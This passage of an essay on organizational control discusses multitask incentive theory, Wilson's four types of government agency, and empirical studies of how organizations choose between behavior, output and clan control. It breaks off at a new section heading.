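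In most jobs a small bonus will not drain all the effort from other tasks. Holmström and Milgrom also give a general formula for two tasks when only one is measured. Suppose a unit of effort on speed is worth v to the plant, a unit on safety is worth w, and each additional unit of speed draws k units away from safety. As long as the technician still does some of both, the best bonus on speed is

b = (v − k·w)/(1 + r·c·σ²)

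where c now reflects how quickly additional speed becomes costly once he has adjusted his effort on safety. Take r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 0.5, and let v = 1 and k = 0.5. If safety is worth nothing, the bonus is 0.5, as before. If it is worth 1, the bonus falls to 0.25. If it is worth 3, the bonus is −0.25, which would be a fine for working fast. A technician can always work slowly, so a fine might only encourage him to stall, and the practical answer is no bonus. When the tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than in the single-task model.

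If the plant has even a poor measure of safety, it can pay a bonus on that too. But when the technician finds the tasks equally tiring, he will do both only if an hour of each earns him the same. A large safety bonus would make his pay depend heavily on luck, so the plant has to keep both bonuses small.

A precise measure can also be a bad proxy. Holmström describes a case, based on work by George Baker, in which an agent can raise the measured result through useful effort or through manipulation. If effort e on either one costs him e²/2 and each unit of effort adds one unit to the measure, a bonus of b produces b units of useful work and b units of manipulation. The surplus is b − b², which is largest at b = 0.5. Luck doesn't affect the measure, so the single-task formula would give a full bonus of 1. At that rate, the total cost of effort would equal the value of the useful work, leaving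 no surplus.

### Rules, ownership and separate jobs

If the plant keeps bonuses weak, the technician has less reason to work instead of attending to private business, such as personal phone calls. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than limit it, since a rule against all personal calls is easier to enforce than one allowing them for 2 percent of the day. The weaker the bonus, the more time an employee will spend on whatever private business he is allowed, so the employer should ban more of it. A salesperson on high commission can be left free of such bans, because the hours she wastes reduce her own pay. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are partly a sensible substitute for incentive pay when performance can't be measured well.

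Sometimes the principal can give the agent ownership of the result that can't be measured. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus, while a franchisee kept at least 90 percent of sales. The franchisee also has a stake in the restaurant's future value, so the chain can reward her heavily for sales without worrying that she will neglect everything else. This helps less with safety, because a technician cannot own a chemical plant's future accidents in any useful sense, and much of the harm would fall on the neighbors.

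The plant could also give the two tasks to different people, paying one technician a large bonus for servicing pumps and another a fixed wage for checking for leaks. Holmström and Milgrom modeled two identical workers sharing many small tasks, and found that the employer should give one worker all the tasks easiest to measure and the other all the hardest. The first worker gets strong incentives and a heavier workload. Each task should also have only one person responsible for it, because if two people bear the risk of the same result, the employer has to pay both of them for bearing it.

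They warned that their model "caricatures" how employers construct jobs, because it lets employers separate any task from any other, which they often can't do in practice. A technician who services pumps too quickly may leave a seal loose, and no division of duties removes his choice between speed and care. The model also leaves out that he may create hazards faster than his colleague can find them. Splitting tasks works better when the checker can examine finished work without depending on the person who did it, which is the idea behind using outside evaluators at AI developers.

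### What fixed pay depends on

The fixed wage succeeded in the example because the technician was content to work eight hours without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom explicitly assume this, arguing that people may enjoy work up to some limit. The assumption doesn't affect the best bonus in the usual single-task model, but the conclusion here depends on it. If the technician would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would get the plant neither servicing nor leak checks, and a speed bonus would get it only servicing. The day would be worth nothing either way, and the plant would have to find some measure of safety or hire somebody else.

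He also has to be indifferent between the tasks. If he slightly prefers servicing pumps, perhaps because colleagues thank him when a pump starts again and nobody notices a leak check, he will neglect safety even on a fixed wage. Fixed pay removes one reason to neglect safety but doesn't give him a reason to attend to it. That reason has to come from the technician himself, or from a manager whose instructions he follows when he has nothing to lose by obeying. This is less than Ouchi's clan requires and closer to what Ouchi called legitimate authority, the employee's acceptance that a superior may direct the work.

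Some of the other assumptions matter less. If neglecting leak checks cost the plant only a little, the extra servicing could be worth the loss, and a modest speed bonus would make sense. Holmström and Milgrom also thought their model was best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A leak missed today may cause an accident long after that, so an honest manager may need several years to discover that the speed bonus was a mistake.

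Fixed pay does not remove every incentive either. In his lecture, Holmström notes that people work to impress whoever decides on promotions, and that they concentrate on what those people can see. If the plant promotes whoever services the most pumps, workers have a reason to rush even without a speed bonus in their contracts. An employer can reduce what employees gain by neglecting unseen work if it bases raises and promotions on seniority, as Ouchi's Japanese firms did with pay.

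## Wilson's answer: four kinds of agency, each managed differently

The manager of the chemical plant could decide what to pay her technician, what to forbid him and whom to promote. Most managers in government have much less control over these decisions. In *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson thought that how they manage depends largely on what they can see. Where they can see neither the work nor its results, he expected them to react to complaints, with a good deal of mistrust between them and their staff.

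Wilson divided an agency's people into executives, managers and operators. Operators do the work the agency exists for, such as policing, teaching or inspecting factories. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, rates this division as perhaps Wilson's greatest achievement in the study of administration, and traces his categories back to his 1968 book on the police. The four types of agency depend on what managers can see of their operators:

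| | Results visible | Results not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Work visible** | Production: Postal Service, retirement pensions | Procedural: workplace safety inspection, an army in peacetime |
| **Work not visible** | Craft: Forest Service, Army Corps of Engineers | Coping: schools, police patrol |

Hollandsworth (2021), in *Institutionalizing Performance Management*, calls Wilson's four kinds of agency ideal types, and real agencies fit them only roughly. Wilson classified agencies by judgment, though Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, later quantified how visible their results are.

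### Production agencies

A postal manager can watch clerks sort the mail and check whether letters arrive on time. She can set a standard, see which offices fall short and work out why. The Social Security Administration could do the same when its main job was paying pensions to retired people. Wilson thought efficiency was a realistic aim in agencies like these.

Managers may concentrate too much on the results that are easiest to count. For decades the FBI reported figures such as arrests, convictions and recovered stolen cars, which agents could improve by taking easy cases. In the 1970s its director, Clarence Kelley, told field offices to put the quality of cases ahead of the quantity.

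Holmström and Milgrom's model explains part of this, but it assumes that the employer knows what each task is worth. In government, people disagree about that. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an abridged chapter of *Bureaucracy*, imagines a welfare department that pays every claim within 24 hours. One senator is pleased, while another is annoyed because the department is almost certainly paying many people who do not qualify. The department could measure both speed and accuracy, but there is no objective standard for trading one against the other. So legislators have not let welfare staff earn large bonuses for either.

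Managers may also see a problem clearly and be unable to fix it. Wilson compares a Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles office, where getting a license could take 45 minutes or more, with a nearby McDonald's. McDonald's has far more rules than the Registry. Its 600-page operations manual gives the thickness of a french fry in thirty-seconds of an inch. The usual explanation, that the Registry has too many rules, therefore doesn't account for the wait. The Registry lost 400 workers in 1981, about a quarter of its staff, while its workload was rising. If the office's manager had shortened the lines, drivers would have come from Boston and the lines would have grown again. Wilson concludes that legislators want to spend the amount that spreads discontent equally among the offices.

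### Procedural agencies

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States, is one of Wilson's procedural agencies. Its managers can read an inspector's report, check that she followed the required steps and visit the site themselves. They cannot easily tell whether her inspections prevented injuries, because these also depend on the machinery, the workers and how busy the factory is. Likewise, officers in a peacetime army can inspect rifles and drills every day, but they cannot tell whether the training was any good unless there is a war.

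Managers in this position write detailed instructions for each task, called standard operating procedures, and watch closely to see that people follow them. How an inspector does her job then matters more than whether it works. Wilson saw that an organization could in principle leave such work to the judgment of trained professionals, but he thought a government agency could seldom risk this when the results were doubtful or controversial.

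Procedures do not stop people from favoring the easy parts of their job. The policy consultant davekasten, reviewing *Bureaucracy*, recounts that OSHA inspectors concentrated on minor safety violations that were clear and easy to write up, and neglected more serious health hazards that were hard to measure. An inspector can photograph a missing guardrail, but a solvent in the air may take twenty years to make somebody ill. A manager who reads the files will find properly completed citations and may never notice the hazards that inspectors did not pursue.

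### Craft agencies

Labor Department investigators who enforce the minimum wage visit employers alone, so their managers do not see how they question a bookkeeper or bargain over a settlement. But the managers can see whether the employer paid the wages owed. A Forest Service supervisor cannot follow a ranger around a remote district either, but can look at the forest afterwards.

Craft agencies can judge people by their results, but they also need people who restrain themselves when they are alone, because it matters how they get those results. A store may not mind much if a fashion buyer is rude to suppliers, as long as her dresses sell. But a government investigator who gets a confession by threats has broken the law, and a manager who sees only the solved case will reward him for it. Wilson thought craft agencies got this restraint from a professional ethos. Foresters and engineers learn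 standards in their training, and an agency with a strong sense of mission adds its own.

But an ethos can support the wrong aims. Engineers who like building dams may be slow to accept that a river does not need one. A strong mission does not guarantee restraint. The FBI had one under J. Edgar Hoover, but its agents still spied illegally on political groups. The public learned how widespread this was only after activists burgled an FBI office in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers.

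Results in craft agencies are also easier to see case by case than as a whole. The Labor Department knows whether a particular employer paid what it owed, but not how many others are underpaying people who never complain. If it counts only successful cases, it has the same problem the FBI once had.

### Coping agencies

A principal can sit in on a lesson, but the teacher will probably teach differently while being watched. Test scores alone do not show how much pupils learned from the teacher, since they also learn at home and from each other. A police lieutenant has the same trouble judging the work of officers on patrol.

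Wilson was pessimistic about what such managers can do. They can hire carefully, though they have little idea who will turn out well, and they can try to create good conditions for work they cannot define. Otherwise they mostly wait for a complaint or a crisis, then step in without knowing whether the complaint is fair or the crisis is typical.

This leads to conflict, because operators and managers respond to different pressures. A teacher alone with thirty children has to keep order before she can teach anything, and an officer who walks into a brawl has to stop it. Wilson called these pressures situational imperatives. The manager, who was not there, hears about the incident from an angry parent or a council member and has to give them an answer. Staff come to value a manager who backs them up, and suspect that he will sacrifice them to quiet a complaint. The manager suspects that staff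 are hiding things from him, and has no good record to check whether they are.

Complaints are a poor guide to an officer's performance, even when they are honest. Suppose one officer stops 200 people in a month and receives four complaints, while a colleague stops 20 and receives one. The colleague has fewer complaints but two and a half times as many per stop. An officer who stops nobody will receive no complaints about stops. Neither the number of complaints nor the rate shows whether the stops made anyone safer.

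Managers may also fall back on the few things they can count, such as traffic tickets, and run that part of the department like a production agency. The subject index of *Bureaucracy* lists police departments under production agencies. Counting tickets gives managers something to control, but it does not show them how an officer handles a family quarrel.

### Constraints before goals

Wilson believed that public managers of every type pay more attention to constraints than to goals. A constraint is anything an agency must do or avoid while it pursues its main purpose, such as treating suspects lawfully or buying from the lowest bidder.

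Wilson named three limits that bind government agencies much more tightly than firms. Their members cannot lawfully keep what the agency earns or saves, their managers cannot freely decide how to use labor and capital, and outsiders set their goals. With few exceptions, a federal agency must return unspent money to the Treasury when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so its staff gain nothing by saving. Wilson said that business managers watch the "bottom line" and government managers watch the "top line", meaning the constraints.

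Outsiders can see a broken rule more easily than a success. Wilson remarked that police chiefs seldom lose their jobs when crime rises or win promotion when it falls, but a persuasive claim that officers beat a prisoner can end a chief's career. A chief can always dispute the blame for crime, but a beating has a specific victim and date, and it breaks a rule that everyone knows. Similarly, school administrators can survive poor reading scores more easily than a fight over a controversial textbook.

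Wilson thought this made public managers cautious and more concerned with equal treatment than with efficiency. It also gave agencies a reason to employ more managers and leave operators less discretion, to prevent rule-breaking. Reform can make this worse. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the book, Wilson noted that attempts to fix one weakness in a bureaucracy often add rules that make it impossible for the agency to adapt.

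The claim is less true of police and schools than it was in 1989, because a chief or a principal can now get into trouble over poor figures as well as scandals. In 1994 New York's police department began questioning precinct commanders about their crime figures, and since 2002 federal law has put pressure on American schools with low test scores.

Wilson's argument also needs qualifying, because many breaches are as hard to see as successes. When an officer is alone with a suspect, the suspect may be the only other witness. Managers respond to the breaches that somebody reports and others believe. A well-connected parent can get a complaint heard more easily than a prisoner can, so managing by complaint protects some people much better than others.

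### Success without an operational goal

Agencies often have to watch constraints because their goals give them so little guidance. A goal is operational if people can compare it with the actual state of affairs and agree on whether they have reached it. Delivering a letter by Thursday is an operational goal, but the State Department's task of promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States is not. Wilson suggested that the department's bureau chiefs could not prove they had met their objectives.

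In his 1993 essay on agency success, written about prisons and the police, Wilson asks what to do about such goals. Private schools, colleges and hospitals have goals that are just as vague, but in a competitive market they do not strictly need to define success, because those that fail will close. Their heads look for early signs of trouble before that happens, and have more reason to do so than public executives because their pay and tenure vary more. A police department does not face this competition, and its budget mostly reflects past funding and the city's finances, and only occasionally public worry about crime or misconduct.

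Wilson advised using the small-scale measures of policing described earlier, with safer and more orderly neighborhoods as the goal. He thought the police should first ask where they can make a difference, since some neighborhoods almost police themselves and others have problems too deep for any feasible effort to fix. He saw a parallel in research on effective schools, where the immediate goals were fewer fights and quieter classrooms rather than higher test scores. He expected only a minority of police chiefs and school officials to want to work this way.

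If it works, this advice turns part of a coping agency into a craft agency. A captain cannot watch every officer, but he can find out whether a particular bar still has brawls on Saturday nights.

The essay deals less well with constraints such as fair play and civil behavior. Wilson left these out to keep it short and wrote that they would complicate his argument but not change it, though they might change it a good deal. If officers clear a street corner by harassing everyone there, the count of people loitering will fall. The captain then has a good measure of order but no measure of fairness, much like the plant manager who could count serviced pumps but not leak checks. To learn whether his officers acted fairly, he would need to ask the people they moved on as well as the residents who wanted them gone.

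### Wilson's grid over Ouchi's

Wilson knew some of Ouchi's vocabulary, since the index of *Bureaucracy* has an entry for "performance ambiguity". Their answers look like this side by side:

| What managers can see | Ouchi | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Work and results | Behavior or output control, whichever is cheaper | Set standards and compare results |
| Only work | Behavior control | Standard procedures and close watching |
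| Only results | Output control | Judge results and rely on a professional ethos |
| Neither | Clan control | Hire carefully and react to complaints |

They agree in substance on the top three rows, although they agree less about procedures than they seem to. In Ouchi's tin-can plant, managers know that the right steps produce a good can. OSHA's managers know only that an inspector followed the steps. Managers in Wilson's procedural agencies can therefore control work tightly without knowing whether it achieves anything. If work is visible only when a manager can tell whether it is good or bad, some of OSHA's work belongs in the bottom row.

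In the bottom row, Ouchi expected shared values and Wilson expected mistrust, perhaps because Ouchi's main example was a corporate laboratory, while Wilson wrote about government, where managers lack control over goals, hiring and money.

Of these, control over money explains the least. Government pay commonly depends on grade and length of service, much as it did in the Japanese firms that Ouchi admired, and agency theory also recommends weak bonuses for work like this. Hiring matters more, because clan control begins with selection. A federal manager must work within limits set by Congress, the courts and three oversight offices, and cannot easily dismiss someone who does not fit. Goals also matter, because a school principal will struggle to build a shared aim if the school board, the courts and the parents want different things and can change their minds.

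But these limits cannot be the whole explanation, because the Forest Service and the Corps of Engineers both developed strong shared values and a clear sense of mission under civil-service rules. Both are craft agencies, and their visible results probably helped. A young ranger can see what a well-managed forest looks like, but a new police officer has no comparable way to learn what a well-policed district is.

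Wilson claimed that private schools, which do the same unobservable work but have more freedom in hiring, on average educate children better and need fewer managers. An editor's note in the reprinted chapter warns that the evidence is very controversial. Even if Wilson was right, the comparison would not show that hiring makes the difference, because private schools also choose their pupils and parents choose the schools.

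Another explanation is that teachers and police officers deal with people who can complain, such as a parent whose child is suspended or a driver whose car is searched. A police captain has to answer to many angry outsiders, and his officers know this. A research director rarely has to when a chemist's experiment fails, so it is less risky for him to trust her.

Police officers often have strong shared values, including loyalty to each other when a supervisor starts asking questions. This resembles Alvesson's shop floor, where workers shared a norm that management did not. The officers have a clan, but their managers are not fully part of it. Officers lack the kind of profession that Ouchi's laboratory relied on. In his 1993 essay, Wilson wrote that policing has no clear standards enforced by knowledgeable peers, except when a department is in trouble and outside experts come in to evaluate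 it.

A public research laboratory would help separate these explanations, because it must follow government hiring rules but few outsiders would complain about its research. Wilson discusses an experiment that gave managers at Navy laboratories in California more freedom over job grades and pay, but he treats the laboratories as a case of personnel reform, not as coping agencies. On the evidence in his book, limits on hiring and goals make a clan harder to build, and outside complaints set managers against whatever clan the staff form. A private organization could have the second problem too, if its unobservable work affected outsiders.

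Ouchi's later work is closer to Wilson's. Coping agencies may be the case Ouchi speculated about in 1980, in which control is purely ceremonial, though Wilson also described what happens when that control fails and somebody complains.

### How an agency changes type

An agency can change from one kind to another. In Wilson's example, an army is procedural in peacetime, and officers control it by drill and inspection. In battle, a colonel can no longer see what each platoon is doing, but he soon learns whether it took the hill. The army is then a craft organization and depends on soldiers to act sensibly when no officer is watching.

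An army has to prepare for war while it is still a procedural organization. The German army that defeated France in 1940, the opening case in *Bureaucracy*, had trained its junior officers to pursue a general mission in their own way instead of waiting for detailed orders. Such training is difficult in peacetime because inspectors can see a badly kept barracks but not whether a lieutenant would show initiative under fire. An army may easily promote the wrong people for years before a war reveals the mistake.

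Results are not always visible in war either. The Vietnam War had no stable front line whose movement would have shown who was winning, and American commanders relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. An army fighting that kind of war is closer to a coping agency.

A new task can have the same effect as a war. A Social Security clerk has to establish little more than an applicant's age and earnings to pay a retirement pension. When the agency took on disability benefits, its staff had to judge whether people were unable to work, and a manager could check the paperwork more easily than the judgment. As davekasten retells Wilson's account, the agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed and its conflicts with Congress seemed endless. The book's index lists Social Security as both a production and a procedural agency.

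Staff sometimes see such a change coming and resist it. According to davekasten, the FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations because agents could solve a kidnapping but could not end drug trafficking, however many dealers they arrested.

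## Whether organizations choose controls as the theories predict

Ouchi, Eisenhardt and Wilson all predicted how managers would control people, depending on what the managers can see. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by checking which controls organizations use. Fewer have tested whether organizations perform better when they use the predicted control. An organization could use it without performing better. For example, a store might pay commission only because the store next door does.

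### Commission or salary

Eisenhardt tested her four hypotheses in a shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area. She approached all 95 specialty stores with less than 8,000 square feet of selling space and got usable answers from 54, which had about eight employees on average. She counted a store as using behavior control if it paid its salespeople only a salary or an hourly wage, and output control if it paid them any commission.

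She measured task programmability by asking managers and salespeople how much help customers received, how carefully customers chose, how long a typical sale took and how long the job took to learn. A clerk who only rings up purchases is easier to supervise than someone selling cameras, who may spend half an hour with one customer and need a different approach for the next. She used store size, the number of employees and the number of salespeople per supervisor to judge how easily managers could watch their staff. Commission takes extra administration, so she assumed it was a greater burden for small chains and family firms. She measured risk by the number of competitors and the failure rate in each line of merchandise.

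Together these four factors explained 49 percent of the variation in how stores paid (an R² of 0.49). They also sorted most of the stores correctly:

| | Store paid salary | Store paid commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted salary** | 27 | 3 |
| **Model predicted commission** | 6 | 18 |

The model classified 45 of the 54 stores correctly, or 83 percent. Guessing "salary" for every store would have been correct for 33, or 61 percent. (Eisenhardt's text gives 61 percent as the score for random guessing, but her table shows that she swapped the two baselines.) She fitted the model to the same stores it classified, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate in another shopping center.

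Programmability was by far the best predictor, with a test statistic of 27.8 (a higher number means stronger evidence), compared with 6.1 for ease of supervision, 4.7 for the cost of running commissions and 3.6 for risk. The variable from Ouchi's theory therefore predicted better than the ones from economics. Risk was the weakest predictor, which fits the mixed evidence on risk and bonuses from other occupations. But the setting may not have given the economic theory a fair test. These stores hardly used budgets or other formal measures of what salespeople did, so the study could not show much about the effect of buying information.

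The study is good evidence of what these stores chose, but Eisenhardt did not measure how well they performed. She picked retailing partly because it is close to a competitive market, where a theory of efficient control should describe what firms do. This assumes that competition removes stores with the wrong pay plan. A poor location probably costs a store much more than a poor pay plan does, so a store in a good location could keep the wrong plan for years.

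The stores also covered only half of the grid. All of them could count their sales, so they all belonged in the left-hand column, where results are visible. They differed in whether the manager could also specify and check the work. Eisenhardt deliberately chose a setting where shared values would hardly matter, since turnover was high, promotions were rare and stores did not select salespeople rigorously. This made the comparison of salary and commission cleaner but left clan control untested.

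### Watching and measuring at the same time

Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that managers' use of behavior control (watching how staff work) was independent of their use of output control (measuring staff's results). If the two were alternatives, managers who relied more on one should have relied less on the other.

They found that managers used behavior control and output control for different reasons. Managers used behavior control when they knew which actions led to the desired result and could therefore give useful instructions, as the grid predicts. They seemed to use output control when they needed legitimate evidence of performance, a reason the grid does not include. A research director who has to defend her budget needs figures to show her superiors, whether or not those figures reflect how well her chemists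 work. Managers may therefore use output control even where, according to Ouchi's later theory, it cannot work.

Eisenhardt thought her results contradicted Ouchi and Maguire, because small chains, for which commissions are expensive to run, seemed to supervise their staff more closely instead. Her evidence for this is weak because she measured how easily managers could watch staff, not how much they did. She also treated small stores as easy to watch, so if small chains tend to have small stores, the same pattern would appear even if no manager had substituted supervision for commissions.

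Another difference is that Ouchi and Maguire asked about watching and measuring, while Eisenhardt asked about pay. A manager who pays salaries can still check each salesperson's sales every evening, and one who pays commission can still watch how her staff treat customers. The pay plans were also less distinct than the either-or classification suggests, since most of the commission stores paid a salary as well. Both findings could be right, because a store has to choose some basis for pay but can still monitor other things.

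### What the controller knows

Ouchi's grid takes into account whether managers know which actions produce the desired result, but not how this knowledge differs between managers. Kirsch (1996) argued in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* that the knowledge of the particular person in control matters. She surveyed 96 participants in 32 projects that developed information systems, and compared the project sponsors' use of behavior, output and clan control. She also included self-control, which roughly means that people set their own goals and track their own progress.

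The amount of behavior control depended on the combination of how much sponsors monitored the work and how much they knew about developing systems. This makes sense because a sponsor who is a former programmer can look at a design and see that it will fail, while a sponsor from marketing may only see people typing. The same project can therefore be in the upper row of the grid for one sponsor and the lower row for another. An organization can make work more visible by putting someone in charge who understands it, without adding reports or supervisors.

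Kirsch found no relationship between clan control and any of the factors she tested. If Ouchi was right, sponsors should have used clan control more when they knew little about the work and could not measure the results well. Her study tested that prediction more directly than the other studies here, and the results did not support it.

This is not strong evidence against Ouchi, though. A study of 32 projects has less than a four-in-five chance of detecting a simple correlation unless the correlation is at least about 0.5. A project team may also break up before its members develop common values, so a sponsor might need a clan but be unable to form one. A theory based only on what managers can observe would not account for this.

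### Whether controls strengthen each other

Ouchi suggests one form of control for most cells of his grid, but Kirsch found that the forms were correlated and concluded that organizations probably use several together. Whether they should depends partly on how the controls affect each other. Economists call two controls complements if each works better alongside the other, and substitutes if each makes the other less useful. Suppose that close supervision and careful hiring would each raise a team's output by 10 units on their own. They are complements if together they raise it by 25 units, and substitutes if together they raise it by only 12, in which case a manager who already has one may not want to pay for the other.

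Organizations may use two controls together even if the controls aren't complements. A rich company, for example, may do more of everything, including supervision it doesn't need. To test whether two controls are complements, researchers have to compare performance with each control alone, with both and with neither.

Liu, Yetton and Sauer (2010), in *Organizational control and project performance*, argue that Ouchi's model predicts which controls managers will choose, and that later research has mostly assumed these choices improve performance. Their own model predicts that when a task is well understood, supervision and targets are complements, because targets make people work harder and supervision makes sure they work on the right things. But they expected targets and careful hiring to be partial substitutes, because deadlines and rewards can reduce the interest that well-chosen people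 already take in their work.

They surveyed Australian construction contractors and information services companies, and report support for eight of their nine hypotheses about single controls and combinations. This gives some support to the idea that combinations matter, but a survey can't easily separate cause from effect. A contractor whose projects are going well can be more selective in hiring, so careful hiring could result from success as well as contribute to it. *Formal and Informal Control as Complement or Substitute* also links the question to the kind of task, so a single answer for all organizations seems unlikely.

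Experiments can separate cause from effect more easily. According to *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020), the accounting scholar Joan Luft drew on experimental evidence to argue that formal controls also influence behavior they cannot enforce, by creating trust or distrust or by making people want to return a favor or a slight. A laboratory that starts logging its chemists' hours can't force them to think harder, but it may convince them that the director distrusts them, and they may stop volunteering ideas. This side effect could be larger than the direct effect in the lower right-hand cell, where the organization depends heavily on effort it cannot enforce. It could also be positive if the staff regard the control as fair.

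The same paper quotes David Otley, another accounting scholar, complaining that most studies look at only one or two parts of an organization's control system. This is a serious problem if controls affect each other. For example, researchers might credit commissions with an improvement that came from the better salespeople the commissions attracted.

Of these studies, Laura Cardinal's 2001 study of pharmaceutical research and development comes closest to Ouchi's example of a research laboratory. Liu and colleagues report that careful selection and training were associated with more innovation, as Ouchi would have expected, but so was output control, which by his theory should have been of little use. They suggest that a demanding goal can help even when nobody knows how to reach it, because it pushes people to search for new methods.

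Cardinal's finding about selection supports Ouchi less than it seems. She studied "input control", which covers employees' skills and knowledge as well as their values, so better-trained chemists might discover more whether or not they care about the company's aims. Researchers have also not agreed on which form of control belongs in this cell. Ouchi put ritual there in 1977 and clan control in 1979, and the management scholar Scott Snell replaced clan control with input control in 1992. Cardinal's finding about output control may not apply to every laboratory, because if a researcher can count a company's innovations, its managers can too. The results of some pharmaceutical research may therefore be easier to observe than those of the laboratory Ouchi had in mind.

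### Federal agencies

Government agencies have a wider range of tasks than a shopping center, including many whose results are hard to observe. Resh and Cho measured how observable results were by coding more than 20,000 objectives that United States federal agencies stated in their performance reports for 2000 to 2012. They counted an objective as observable if achieving it could be credited directly to the agency's own programs, and as unobservable if it depended on other organizations or on social and economic conditions. For example, answering benefit claims within thirty days would count as observable, and reducing poverty as unobservable.

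This is much better than classifying agencies by intuition, but it covers only one reason a result may be hard to see. An objective could be entirely within an agency's control and still take twenty years to achieve. Agencies also write their own objectives, so one with a vague mission might list tasks it knows it can complete, which would make its results look more visible than they are.

Resh and Cho used the coding to test Wilson's ideas about leadership rather than control. They took from him the proposition that career officials would manage production and craft agencies better than political appointees, and that the reverse would hold in procedural and coping agencies. They found that politicization reduced performance in production and craft agencies, as the proposition implies. Vacancies in appointed posts were associated with lower performance only in agencies that fit none of the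 four types well.

Their study is useful because it does test performance. It suggests that the right kind of management depends partly on whether an agency's results are visible. But harm from politicization where results are visible does not show that appointees help where results are not visible. The study also doesn't address whether either kind of leader should control staff by rules, measures or shared values.

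Hollandsworth came closer to studying the choice of control. American law requires federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress, but managers can still ignore the figures when they make decisions. To see which managers used them, he drew on a 2017 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey covered 24 agencies with more than 90 percent of federal staff and asked about nine uses of the figures, such as setting priorities, allocating resources and correcting problems.

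Hollandsworth expected production agencies to use performance information most, because both their work and their results are easy to observe. Craft agencies came out ahead instead, which he called unexpected:

| Type | Agencies | Use of performance information, compared with production agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 9, including the Social Security Administration | baseline |
| Procedural | Education, Housing and Urban Development, Office of Personnel Management | −0.02 |
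| Craft | Energy, NASA, Environmental Protection Agency | +0.19 |
| Coping | 9, including State and Homeland Security | −0.05 |

Only the difference for craft agencies was statistically significant.

Ouchi's grid makes this result less surprising. Managers in a production agency can watch the work instead of measuring results if that is cheaper. Managers in a craft agency cannot watch the work, so they need information about results more. Hollandsworth's prediction was based on how much information managers have, while Ouchi's reasoning also takes into account what else they could use. The two can lead to opposite predictions, because managers with good information about results may rely on it less if they can also watch the work.

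The match is only rough, however. The survey's performance information included measures of efficiency and of the work itself as well as results. Managers also used it for purposes other than controlling employees, such as planning programs and running contracts. Hollandsworth offers a different explanation, that agencies with a technical or scientific mission are used to working with data. NASA, for example, had its own system of program reviews in addition to the one the law required. His data cannot distinguish between that explanation and the grid's.

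The finding is also fragile. It rests on only three craft agencies, too few for the usual tests of statistical significance to be reliable. In a separate analysis that allowed for other differences between agencies, the Department of Energy scored 0.20 above the average, the Environmental Protection Agency scored 0.05 above it, and NASA, which Hollandsworth considers the purest craft agency of the three, scored 0.02 below it. The surprising result may therefore come mostly from the Department of Energy.

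His way of sorting the agencies adds to the doubt. He classified them by how much their managers said they used output and outcome measures, compared with managers elsewhere. This puts the National Science Foundation among the production agencies, although it pays for basic research, whose results can take decades to appear. Wilson's examples of craft agencies, the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, are counted within the Departments of Agriculture and Defense, which are both classified as coping agencies. His finding that coping agencies adopt fewer measures than production agencies is also partly circular, because he classified agencies by their managers' reported use of measures.

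The evidence on how coping agencies use information is somewhat better, because it comes from different survey questions. For seven of the nine uses, managers in coping agencies had about 18 to 38 percent lower odds of reporting heavier use than managers in production agencies, although one of the seven differences was only weakly significant. Both Ouchi and Wilson would expect this, since a manager without good measures has little to use. But it shows only that these managers rely less on measurement, and they might be relying on shared values, on complaints, or on nothing in particular.

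In Hollandsworth's statistical models, an agency's type explained less than half a percent of the variation in how managers used performance information. The capacity to evaluate performance and a culture of accountability and empowerment predicted this use much better. If the finding about culture is right, shared norms and formal measures may support each other instead of being substitutes. But in his case-by-case comparison of agencies, such a culture helped them adopt measures and did not help them use the information.

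### The cell that nobody has tested properly

These studies therefore support the grid best where results are visible. They do not show that organizations usually choose clan control when neither the work nor its results can be observed, or that organizations that choose it then perform better.

Part of the difficulty is that clan control is hard to detect. If a survey asks managers about targets, rules and supervision, researchers could mistake a strong clan for an absence of control, as Ouchi's eager young manager did. Researchers can ask directly about shared values, but people in a weak clan may also say they believe in the mission. To compare Ouchi's theory with Wilson's, researchers would also have to ask how often managers step in only after a complaint, which none of these studies treated as a form of control.

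Measuring performance is harder still, because the results in this cell are by definition hard to see. Krause and Lewis (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, compared agencies with very different tasks by measuring how well each functions internally instead of its results. They argue that the State Department might do excellent work to promote democracy in a region without any visible results, while a badly run agency might get good results by luck. They produced scores for 135 agencies over 19 years between 2002 and 2024.

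The scores rely mostly on what federal employees say in surveys. The table shows how strongly some of the indicators correlated with the underlying score:

| Indicator | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| How employees rate the agency as a place to work | 0.98 |
| Satisfaction with managers above the direct supervisor | 0.94 |
| Whether the agency succeeds in its mission, according to employees | 0.89 |
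| Official ratings of program management, 2002 to 2008 | 0.20 |
| Staff turnover | −0.09 |

Krause and Lewis suggest that the objective indicators are cruder measures of how well an agency works. They may be right, but 13 of the 16 indicators came from surveys, so a score summarizing what the indicators have in common was always likely to reflect mainly the surveys.

A researcher could combine these scores with Resh and Cho's coding to test whether agencies with unobservable results do better when their staff share strong values. The answer would almost certainly be yes, but it would not mean much, because people who believe in their agency's mission are likely to praise it as a workplace and think it succeeds even if it achieves nothing. The test could not separate a strong clan from an effective one. It would be especially misleading for a group like Wilson's police officers, who may be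 very loyal to each other and still fail the public.

Outsiders may still learn something from the scores that they can't learn from official figures. Krause and Lewis note that the Department of Veterans Affairs' score fell before the scandal over its hospital waiting lists became public in 2014. This is one case they noticed afterwards, and scores may also have fallen at agencies where no scandal followed. But the employees had seen the work themselves, while officials in Washington relied on the waiting times that hospitals reported.

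## What happens when unobservable work is run by numbers or rules

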